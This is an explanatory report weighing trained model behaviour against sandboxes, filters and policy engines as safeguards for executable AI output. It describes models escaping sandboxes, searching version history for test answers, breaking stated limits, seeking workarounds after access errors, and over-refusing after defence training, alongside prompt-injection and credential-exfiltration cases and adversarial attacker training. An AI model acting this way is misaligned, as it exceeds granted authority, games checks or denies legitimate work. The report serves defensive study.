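# Where safety for executable AI output should be enforced: in the model or in filters and sandboxes

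## How model text becomes running code

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. People read much of that text, but other programs also process a good deal of it, and some act on it. For example, a web browser turns HTML into a page and loads whatever the page refers to, a shell (the program that takes typed commands) carries out a command, and a database runs a query. Active content is text that a program interprets and acts on in this way, and a sink is the place where it takes effect.

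Developers can make executable model output safer by training the model so that it seldom writes anything harmful, or by putting ordinary software between the model and the program that runs its output. That software can check the text, rewrite it or limit what it can access. Developers usually do some of both. The disagreement is over which approach can support a safety guarantee, and much of it concerns the short stretch between the model's last computation and the output taking effect.

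### Two outputs, from generation to effect

A model outputs tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in its vocabulary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the prompt into tokens, the model produces new tokens, and software translates these back into text, often piece by piece while the model is still running. At this point the text has not affected anything outside the machines that run the model, and its effect depends on which program receives it next.

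Suppose someone asks a chatbot what a puffin looks like, and the answer includes a photograph from the web. The model writes the image in Markdown, a notation for formatting text, as an exclamation mark followed by a description in square brackets and a web address in parentheses. The chat application passes this to a parser. Under GitHub's specification of Markdown, the parser matches up the brackets and returns an image node, which becomes an image element when the application converts the answer to HTML. Under the HTML standard, maintained by a group called WHATWG, browsers by default fetch an image as soon as the page creates its element, though browser makers may offer fetching on demand instead, for example for people with little bandwidth. The browser therefore requests the photograph from the server at that address and displays it without the user clicking anything.

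That request is how the model's text affects the outside world. It sends the image's address to the server, which commonly records it in a log, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. This doesn't matter when the address only points to a photograph of a puffin. But the model wrote the address, and if it had included something private from the conversation, whoever runs the server could read it. The image itself poses less risk because the HTML standard forbids browsers to run scripts embedded in an image.

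The other example is a coding agent. An agent is a model connected to tools, with a program around it (Bolin calls it the harness) that operates the tools on the model's behalf. In Bolin's example the user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, and this follows:

1. The harness sends the model the request along with a list of available tools. One of them, named "shell", runs a command and returns its output.
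2. The model replies with a structured piece of text that names the shell tool, the command `cat README.md` (which prints the file) and the folder to run it in.
3. The harness reads this reply, runs the command and collects what it prints.
4. The harness appends the printed text to the prompt and queries the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model replies to the user without requesting another tool. A single user prompt can involve hundreds of tool calls, some of which will change files on the user's machine.

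When Claude writes a shell command, the developer's application runs it. *Bash tool*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, states that "Claude doesn't run commands itself." The application runs the commands in a session that stays open between calls, so files and settings left by one command are still there for the next. According to Anthropic's general documentation on tool use, other tools work the same way. The application extracts the arguments from the model's text and then performs the database query, HTTP call or file write.

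In both examples, ordinary code receives the model's output before the text has any effect. The developer decides whether that code inspects, changes or discards the text. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and system functions that running code can reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, which must enforce their own limits.

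### What goes wrong when a sink trusts the text

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, includes skipping this inspection among them. Its entry *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of model output before it reaches other components. OWASP reasons that whoever writes the prompt can steer the output, so an application that trusts the output gives that person indirect access to everything the output controls.

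In a browser, the typical result is cross-site scripting. The application inserts the model's answer into a page unchanged, and a script in the answer runs in the reader's browser as if the site's owner had put it there. Web developers have long used two remedies. Escaping encodes characters so that the browser displays them as text instead of executing them; the angle bracket that would open a script tag appears on the screen as an angle bracket. Sanitizing removes or rewrites the parts of a text that could run and leaves the rest, which suits a chat application that displays bold type and links. OWASP adds that the encoding has to fit the destination, because web pages and databases treat different characters as special.

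If an application passes model output directly to a function that executes strings as shell commands or program code, anyone who can steer the output can run programs on that machine.

Databases take their orders in a language called SQL, and the classic mistake there is to build a query by pasting outside text into it, so that a piece of text meant as a value (a customer's name, for instance) gets read as part of the command. This is SQL injection, and it has a real cure. A parameterised query hands the command and the values to the database separately. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writes that the database engine can then never interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains. (The author is a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes its staff under partial names.)

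Escaping and parameterised queries work only when the application can identify which part of the text is data. It can do this for the puffin answer, but not in an OWASP scenario where a chat feature lets users have a model write database queries. If a user asks for a query that deletes every table, the model writes it, and the tables are deleted unless something checks the query first. Parameters don't prevent this, because the model wrote the command itself and the command is valid. Escaping doesn't solve the problem for the coding agent either, because escaping a shell command thoroughly enough to make it safe would stop it from running.

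When text is meant to run, a control must either check what the text would do or limit what it can reach. A sandbox limits reach, as does a database account without permission to delete tables. An allowlist, which permits only what it names, can serve either purpose. A denylist blocks only what it names, so it lets through whatever its author failed to think of. OWASP's leading recommendation, to treat the model as any other user, makes the most sense here, because a developer who would not let an anonymous visitor delete tables has no better reason to let the model do it.

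OWASP's August 2026 edition moved the entry from fifth place to tenth, the steepest fall on the list, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary. The entry's scope still grew to include terminals that interpret control sequences and applications that automatically fetch whatever the output refers to, which is the puffin's route. Invicti attributes the fall to the other nine risks becoming more urgent and does not think this one has diminished. The exact rank matters little, because three quarters of the score comes from a vote among practitioners and the rest from a collection of 7,714 public incidents.

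### Who or what caused the text

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes three sources of harm: user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. A command that deletes a customer table can result from any of the three, and its text is the same in each case.

Misuse can be careless or malicious. A user may ask an agent to do something plainly harmful, bypass a check that has become annoying, or run a destructive command the user doesn't understand. Developers address deliberate misuse largely with safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests and ignore instructions planted in data. A refusal is the model's decision, normally stated in words, not to do what the user asked. If the model actually stops there, the sink receives a harmless sentence or nothing.

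Refusals help less when the model takes a harmful action that nobody requested, because there is no request to refuse. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The company does not expect such behavior to fade automatically as models improve. Stronger models misread situations and make obvious errors less often than weaker ones, but they are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

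Outsiders mostly use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material a model reads so that the model treats them as its user's. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score applicants' CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The instructions can be in a web page, email, shared document or tool result. Microsoft, describing its own defences, mentions white text on a white background as one way to hide them from the user. Step 4 of the coding agent's loop is an obvious entry point, because whatever the command prints goes straight into the model's next prompt.

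Prompts have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which lets software keep commands and values apart because a database engine processes them differently. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of it. Developers train models to give the developer's instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, and they mark the data to make it easier to recognise. David C regards both methods as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection.

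It is hard to tell from public records how often injection succeeds in practice. Practitioners voted it the top risk in the 2026 edition of OWASP's top ten, but the incident data alone would have left it off the list. According to Invicti, OWASP's explanation is that teams defend against injection so heavily that few clean cases reach the databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers had not yet tried very hard.

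The three sources can also overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a friendly email with a ready-made prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt's setup steps concealed a request to send the machine's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from an outsider but reached Claude as the user's own words, so training a model to distrust planted data would not have caught them.

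A filter in front of a database usually receives a delete command without the conversation that led to it. A rule against deleting tables will block the command whether it comes from a malicious user, a mistake by the model or an instruction planted in its input, but it will also block an administrator who has good reason to delete a table. The model has the whole conversation and could in principle tell these cases apart, but a prompt injection interferes with the judgement it would need to do so.

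### Defences that lower the odds and defences that guarantee

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely but may not prevent or detect every instance, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will not succeed, even in a system with probabilistic parts such as a language model. Its probabilistic measures include carefully written standing instructions to the model, special marking of untrusted text, and a classifier trained on known injection techniques. Its deterministic measures include access permissions, which prevent an assistant from accessing a file regardless of what the model outputs. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injected Markdown image could leak data, Microsoft also deterministically blocked leaks through such images and through certain untrusted links.

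Probabilistic defences are weak partly because of randomness in the system, for example in the step that picks each token, which is the cause Microsoft gives. They are also weak because nobody can work out beforehand how a model would answer every prompt an attacker might write. This would be true even if the model always picked its most likely token and so gave the same answer to the same prompt every time. If the model's output runs under a database account that lacks permission to delete tables, nobody needs to predict the model's answers to know that it can't delete tables through that account.

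Microsoft prefers deterministic defences for their "hard guarantees", but it concedes that they may not be possible in all cases. No fixed rule detects every indirect prompt injection, and the company calls finding one an open research challenge. In such cases it uses probabilistic defences to make attacks harder. When it can neither detect nor mitigate a risk well enough, it asks for the user's consent. For example, its Copilot assistant can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it.

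A deterministic rule also guarantees only what it checks. OpenAI lets its agents fetch a web address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. The company says the check is meant to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself, and that it does not make the page trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. Even when the check works correctly, data could still occasionally leak this way, since OpenAI says only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain a particular user's secrets.

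Deleting a table, leaking a document and running a stranger's program are different harms, and a control that prevents one may not prevent another. Any of them can begin with the user, the model or an outsider. A safety guarantee therefore has to name the harm it excludes. For each kind of harm, which layer can guarantee that it will not happen: the trained model, the software that checks or rewrites its output, or the environment that limits what the output can do?

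## The case for putting the guarantee outside the model

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that no amount of training can enable a model to rule out harm that comes from an action. They distinguish this from content harm, where the text itself is harmful. Disinformation, for example, does the same damage whoever asked for it and whatever software surrounds it. They write content harm as h(out(a)), a function of the output alone. A developer can therefore collect outputs, label the harmful ones and train a model to recognise them. A model that declines to write the harmful text has prevented the harm.

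A command to delete user 7731 is routine when an administrator wants to close that account and harmful when nobody entitled to close it has asked, yet the string is the same both times. Whether the command is safe depends on how the authority the action uses, auth(a), relates to the authority the user granted, A. It also depends on provenance, which is whether the instruction came from the user or from something the agent read. The command contains neither A nor its provenance, so no function of the command alone can decide whether it is safe.

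The two kinds of harm are harder to separate than this suggests. Li and Zhao list leaked secrets under content harm, but a password that is harmless on its owner's screen becomes harmful when a request sends it to a stranger's server.

### Three conditions and one score

An action counts as aligned, in Li and Zhao's sense, when it meets all three of these conditions, so that C(a) ∧ R(a) ∧ B(a) = 1:

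| Condition | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | C(a) = 1 if a accomplishes i | The action does what the user really wanted (the intent i) |
| Restraint | R(a) = 1 if auth(a) ⊆ A | The action uses no authority beyond what the user granted |
| Resistance | B(a) = 1 if not adv(a) | The action does not carry out a malicious request or an injected instruction |

Safety benchmarks commonly label each request malicious or benign and give the model a point for refusing a malicious request or complying with a benign one. The score depends only on the label and whether the model refused, not on auth(a), so two responses that differ only in restraint always get the same score.

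In one example, a request presents the deletion of user 7731 as a demonstration for quality-assurance testing. An ordinary Llama model refused it, but a version with extra training against prompt injection deleted the account. A refusal score would catch this failure if the labeller had marked the request malicious, but it would miss a different failure when the request is genuine. Suppose an administrator asks for that one account to be deleted, and the agent uses a bulk tool that can act on every account in the system. The agent gets full marks for complying with a benign request, just as it would if it had used a tool limited to that account. The administrator probably won't notice the excess access either, because the task succeeded.

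Li and Zhao propose least privilege, a principle from 1970s computer security under which a program gets only the access its task needs. A refusal stops the whole action, whereas least privilege limits how far the action can reach. They want a policy engine, software outside the model that holds A, to compare each proposed action with A and then allow the action, narrow it or send it to a person. Rephrasing an attack does not help it get past a comparison between auth(a) and A. They also take this as an argument for removing injection defences from the model altogether, because those defences made the model less competent in their experiments.

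### The same conclusion from the attacker's side

Security practitioners mostly argue for putting the guarantee outside the model because attackers can keep trying. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, writes in *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, "In application security, 99% is a failing grade." If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would get through at least once 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from failures should do better than that. The "lethal trifecta" is an agent that holds private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out, and Willison advises removing one of the three.

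In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) also asks for coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that deterministically restricts file access and network connections. In June 2026, Willison granted in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"* that the labs' training appears to make injection much harder, but noted that 6,000 failed attempts on one assistant did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. By August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) hoped to be proved wrong about the danger to coding agents but still preferred agents with no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

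David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C argues that developers can't fix this flaw in language models as they can in other programs, and so should plan for what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools. David C also recommends a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

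The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 is milder. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC warns organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, and recommends sandboxes for higher-risk deployments, with network access denied by default where possible. This advice leaves room for the model's own defences, and the news site DIGIT reports that the additional safeguards the NCSC suggests include classifiers as well as deterministic checks. The NCSC had also co-authored the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, that guidance tells organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access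 to sensitive data or critical systems, and ideally to use them only for low-risk tasks.

With an outside control, the developer also doesn't have to work out who caused the harm. Anthropic gives the example of credentials that never enter the sandbox, which can't leak from there whatever the cause. In the company's February exercise with the pasted prompt, an agent in such a sandbox would have had no credentials to send.

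### What defence training did to small models

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reports evidence that training can backfire. It compares ordinary versions of small open-weight models with versions trained to resist prompt injection, using 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging work for agents. StruQ training uses delimiters to separate instructions from data. SecAlign trains a model to prefer a safe response over one that obeys an injected instruction, and Meta SecAlign is Meta's release of that method. Each agent had ten steps to finish a task.

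| Model | Valid first step | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B with StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B with SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B with StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B with SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

According to the paper, StruQ and SecAlign models failed at the first step on 47 to 77% of these benign tasks, compared with about 3% for the ordinary models. At that point the agent had seen only its instructions and the task, so a suspicious tool result could not have caused these failures. StruQ models mostly wrote malformed commands, while SecAlign models mostly refused. One SecAlign model, asked to find a quarterly report, replied that it could not access files, although its prompt listed the file tools.

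SecAlign clearly badly damaged Mistral's performance as an agent. The other results in the table are more favourable to defence training than the paper's headline. Llama with StruQ failed 77% of first steps but still completed 80.4% of tasks, so it usually recovered. Meta SecAlign failed only 5.2% of first steps and completed almost as many tasks as plain Llama 3.

The claim that defended models are also less secure rests on weaker evidence. On a set of 350 difficult prompts, plain Llama 3 refused 82.7% of the attacks, the StruQ version 37.4% and the SecAlign version 26.7%. But Li and Zhao had picked 160 of the 289 attacks because an ordinary model refused them and a defended one complied, so part of the gap comes from how they chose the prompts. They say the set shows what kinds of failure occur and does not estimate overall performance. The later paper's statement that the defended model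 carries out 78% of attacks like the account deletion is based on this set. Mistral's results are mixed. It refused 12.8% of attacks by default, 18.0% after StruQ and 6.6% after SecAlign.

Meta SecAlign also did worse than its base model, refusing 68.0% of attacks compared with 79.6%, but only when the researchers left out the special label for untrusted input. With the label, it matched the base model. Li and Zhao object that a developer would have to know which text is malicious before labelling it. That seems wrong for agents, because the harness can label all text that comes from a tool, malicious or not. When Li and Zhao did this on the AgentDojo tasks, the model completed 89.7% of them.

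These results are weak evidence about frontier models. Li and Zhao expect the mechanism to carry over, perhaps with different magnitudes, but they tested nothing larger than 8 billion parameters, and frontier developers train against injection without their agents failing at the first tool call. The "undefended" Llama had already been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of teaching a model which responses people prefer, so the judgement that made it refuse the deletion was probably also a product of training. The experiment shows that narrow extra training can damage such judgement, but it doesn't rule out training as a way to produce it. The damage is a good reason to test defences on whole tasks.

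### Broader tools than the task needs

Overreach is the part of this case that has evidence from frontier models. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on ordinary requests about email, online shops and files. The models worked with skills, which are written guides to what an agent may do for one kind of task. In one test, the model chose a skill for each of 600 requests. In another, with 1,543 requests, it received a skill with its written limits and chose the tools. The researchers ranked the skills and tools on five levels of privilege, hid the ranks from the model, and made the broader options easier to use.

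Models failed on 35.5 to 52.7% of skill choices and 45.2 to 66.6% of tool choices, either by overreaching or by giving no usable answer. In one case, the user wanted an unread count, any newsletters and a list of folders, and the assigned skill covered only folder counts and message metadata. The model chose a summary tool and a search tool that covered the whole mailbox and required fewer arguments. Models failed on 3 to 17% of skill choices when the wording of the request made the necessary authority fairly explicit, and on 75 to 87% when the wording hinted at a wider scope than the task needed.

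I would not read the tool figures as literal rates of overreach. Li and colleagues count any tool outside a single reference set as over-privileged, even one with no more power than the reference tools, and on the shop tasks no model matched the reference more than 2.2% of the time. The tasks were synthetic, the tools never ran, and the models were not asked to choose the narrowest option. *FORTIS* also compares an action with the least authority the task needs, while condition R compares it with what the user granted, so an agent that searches a whole mailbox with permission can fail the benchmark and still satisfy R.

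Li and Zhao's later remark that models abstain in under 1.5% of cases is also too strong. For tool choices, it holds for six of the ten models, but GPT-5.5 gave no usable answer in 14.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 22.8%. Even allowing for these overstatements, the models did not reliably choose the tool with less authority when a broader one was more convenient. A developer who removes the broader tool doesn't have to rely on the model to avoid it.

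### Is the authority missing from what the model reads?

Li and Zhao show that the output doesn't contain A. They then make the separate claim that the model's input lacks A too, which is often false, because users do state what they authorise ("delete account 7731 and nothing else"). In their own example, Llama even cited missing authorisation when it refused, since it had no verification that this was an approved test environment or that the requester had permission. Their argument applies equally to a filter that sees only the command, because that filter also lacks A.

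Models break limits stated in their prompts. The *FORTIS* tool test put the skill's limits in the prompt in plain language. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B with instructions that prohibited transfers over $1,000 and splitting larger transfers to get around the limit. Llama never recommended a violation in its text-only answers. With a transfer tool, it committed or attempted one in 12 to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. Mistral broke the rule in up to 18% of its text-only answers and up to 76% of cases with the tool. These are older models, so the exact rates may be a poor guide to current ones.

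The argument is stronger without the claim that authority is absent. The prompt can state A, but an attacker may be able to write to the same prompt, as in the February exercise. The model then has to determine which statement of authority is real. A policy engine can store A where no text in the prompt can change it. This supports outside enforcement wherever someone needs a guarantee, but gives no reason to remove the model's training.

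### Who writes the authority down

Limiting an agent to a set of permitted actions is only as effective as the choice of that set. An agent permitted to do everything can't violate the limit, whatever it does, and one with too few permissions can't finish its work. Li and Zhao list how to specify the permitted actions for open-ended tasks as an open problem.

Developers can start from the user permissions an application already has. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a layer that shows the model only the actions the current user may perform and validates each one before the application executes it. In 25 trials on a deployed business application, the system completed 23 tasks with no unsafe action, compared with 17 completed when some of the safety layers were switched off. The test was small, and the system's own designers ran it. Even without the new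 layer, the application's existing checks caught most of the violations.

A coding agent on a laptop has no comparable list, so the vendor may write one. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, came with default rules that allow the agent to install packages a project already declares. Willison pointed out that this would not protect against a compromised package. A deterministic allowlist with the same entry would have the same weakness. Research systems such as Progent, CaMeL and FIDES enforce much finer rules, but somebody still has to write them or let a model derive them from the request. Rules also have to anticipate combinations of actions. For example, a $1,000 limit applied to each transfer separately will allow a $2,000 payment split into two halves.

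In two of Sohail and Haider's trials with the layers off, the model changed the wrong record. The request was well formed and the user had permission to edit both that record and the intended one, so the change passed every check in the application, and no list of permissions could have caught the mistake. In such cases, the full system asks the user which record they mean and has them confirm the change.

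## The case for relying on trained behaviour

A sandbox or policy engine works only if someone can put it between the model and the program that runs the output, which is not always possible. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a program to steal saved passwords, then copies the code from the screen and runs it on another machine. Even if the chat application escapes every character of the answer correctly, the user still gets a working program. Only the model, or the company that serves it, can decline to produce one. Li and Zhao's argument is compatible with this case, because they accept that a developer can train a model not to write text that is harmful in itself.

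### Harmful programs that run elsewhere

A company can block requests and answers with classifiers that run separately from its model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Classifiers act before the user has the text, so they can stop a program that will never run in a sandbox. They are still probabilistic, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version says that the classifiers will continue to block some benign and borderline requests. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no provider can filter the requests or answers. Only the model's trained behaviour is left, and further training can undo it.

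Trained refusal of harmful coding requests has improved, though unevenly. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents about as often as other recent Claude models and still helped with benign and dual-use security work. In plain conversation, it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. Safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt reduced this weakness.

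Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. This matters for the password stealer because the model cannot check a user's claim to be a security tester, although Anthropic can vet the applicant outside the conversation. By contrast, OpenAI trained its model so that the refusal boundary can become stricter for users flagged as potentially high-risk, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

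OpenAI tested Astra without its production classifiers against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusal training. It reports high refusal rates on a fixed set of prompts, half of which came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. In a harder test, the attackers adapted over several turns, and the model passed only if it withheld unsafe help in all n attempts. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, which is some evidence that it learned more than a list of known jailbreaks.

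### Context, and safer ways to do a task

For an agent's own actions, the main argument for relying on training is that the model usually has more information than a filter about who asked for an action and why.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses this point against "AI firewalls", which try to sort malicious input from ordinary input before an agent reads it. The most effective injections now resemble social engineering, the deception con artists use on people. Outside researchers reported one in 2025 that posed as routine correspondence about a staff restructuring and claimed that the assistant had authority to pass on an employee's details. To catch such an injection, a firewall would have to detect the lie, often without the necessary context.

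The agent had more context than a firewall and still followed the instructions in this email in half of the tests. The user's request in those tests was very broad. It told the agent to check every source that might have information about new employees, so planted instructions about employee records would have looked relevant. A narrower request would have given the agent more information for judging whether the instructions were part of its task.

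OpenAI writes that most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT try to send secrets from a conversation to a third party, and that most of these "fail because our safety training causes the agent to refuse". For the rest, it has a software check that blocks the transmission or asks the user to confirm it. This covers only known attacks, and OpenAI is less likely to hear about one that succeeds without leaving a trace in the agent's final answer, because that is mostly what users read.

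Models can also look for another way to do the task, such as archiving a record instead of deleting it. Software can block an action, and some software can narrow or rewrite it, but only in ways its author planned for. A model can also ask a question before it acts. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 raises concerns earlier than previous models, for instance by asking what a requested artifact is for before starting work.

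OpenAI tested something close to this in simulated workplaces with email, browsers, sales software and project-management tools. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions, but each one had a safe route to completion. Some runs included a written policy on when the agent must stop and ask the user for approval. These are the shares of runs with harmful outcomes:

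| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newer model did better without the policy than the older one did with it, so training replaced much of the effect of the written instructions. But the table counts only bad outcomes. A model that gave up early would also score well, so the table doesn't establish how often Astra found the safe route.

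Blocking an action also does not determine what the agent does next. In another OpenAI test, models had just met a barrier, such as an access error, that they should have respected. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without outside controls that would plausibly have stopped many of the workarounds. Even so, a filter with a gap is much safer with a model that stops when blocked than with one that keeps trying.

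### How developers train the behaviour

Developers start by ranking the sources of instructions. System and developer instructions outrank the user's, and text from a web page or tool has no authority of its own. Developers then train the model on examples in which two sources conflict, rewarding the response that follows the higher-ranked one. OpenAI calls a user's attempt to override higher-ranked instructions a "direct" prompt injection, and instructions planted in third-party content an "indirect" one. This report has so far used "prompt injection" to mean only the indirect kind. Ranking does little when the attacker's text has the user's rank, as it did in Anthropic's exercise with the pasted prompt.

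A model also has to recognise an attack that disguises where it came from, and for this developers use adversarial training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained only to attack other models. The training works like this:

1. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as an email body, a banner on a web page or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack.
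2. GPT-Red writes an injection, observes how a defending model responds, and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
4. Both models keep training, so as the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

Once GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to generate injections to train GPT-5.6. Earlier, when it hardened its Atlas browser, OpenAI explained that it trains attackers by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, because the method suits delayed feedback. An attack that makes an agent send an email or a bank transfer can take many steps, and OpenAI notes that the attacker learns late and rarely whether it has succeeded.

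Rewarding the defender for completing the task is meant to prevent the damage that Li and Zhao found in small models, some of which resisted injection partly by refusing ordinary work. OpenAI says that it tested for excessive refusal and that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected.

GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of direct attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", named after the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the attack still sometimes works even though OpenAI has trained against it.

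Preference training covers cases that are hard to score as a plain success or failure. Anthropic, for example, engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. In the standard method, people compare two responses, A and B, to the same prompt, and the developer fits a scoring function r so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of three points gives about 95%. The developer then trains the model to produce responses with higher scores. Because the score depends on the prompt, deleting an account can score well when the administrator asked for it and badly when the instruction came from a web page. OpenAI also trains its models on varied worked examples of its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants them to behave, aiming to develop judgement that carries over to new situations.

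### How often planted instructions still work

Anthropic reports that roughly 0.1% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The success rate rose to around 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures. Anthropic counts classifiers and system prompts as part of the same layer of defence as training, so the rate with training alone could be higher.

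If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, at least one of n attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 100 that gives 9.5%, which is more than Anthropic measured. Rounding could explain the difference, since a rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% but give only 5.8%. Or some scenarios may be much harder to attack than others, and there is good evidence of this for an older model. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Under the formula above, the figure would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt. Some scenarios must therefore have resisted all 200 attempts, while attacks on others succeeded early.

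A low average attack success rate can hide a few serious weaknesses, and an attacker who finds one can exploit it repeatedly. The attacker doesn't need to retry against the same agent. If 100,000 agents each read a malicious web page once, a 0.1% success rate produces about 100 successful attacks.

Real attackers often can't see their attempts fail, which should make their work harder than in an adaptive test, but they may be able to practise beforehand. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI-run vending machine in its office and a simulated agent to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

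Results also depend heavily on the agent's task, so a company that deploys a model as a browser agent learns very little from its coding score. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without safeguards. On the graphical interface, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt even with safeguards on. The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Browser agents, which have to read pages that anyone can write, do much worse. VentureBeat reports a 31.5% success rate per attempt for attacks on one of Anthropic's browser agents, across 129 environments and before safeguards.

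OpenAI's models have quickly improved at resisting prompt injection in reported tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones. OpenAI reports that the indirect failure rate fell to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold reduction. Part of that reduction may come from training against OpenAI's own attackers. The improvement was smaller, about threefold, on 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, where the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. The Astra version in that test had safeguards enabled.

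The improvement doesn't automatically extend to every model in a family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a failure rate of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, a model in the same family as Astra. If OpenAI used the same test for both, GPT-6 Sol fails about 14 times as often as Astra. Switching an agent from one model to the other would change its resistance to injection, even if the rest of the system stayed the same.

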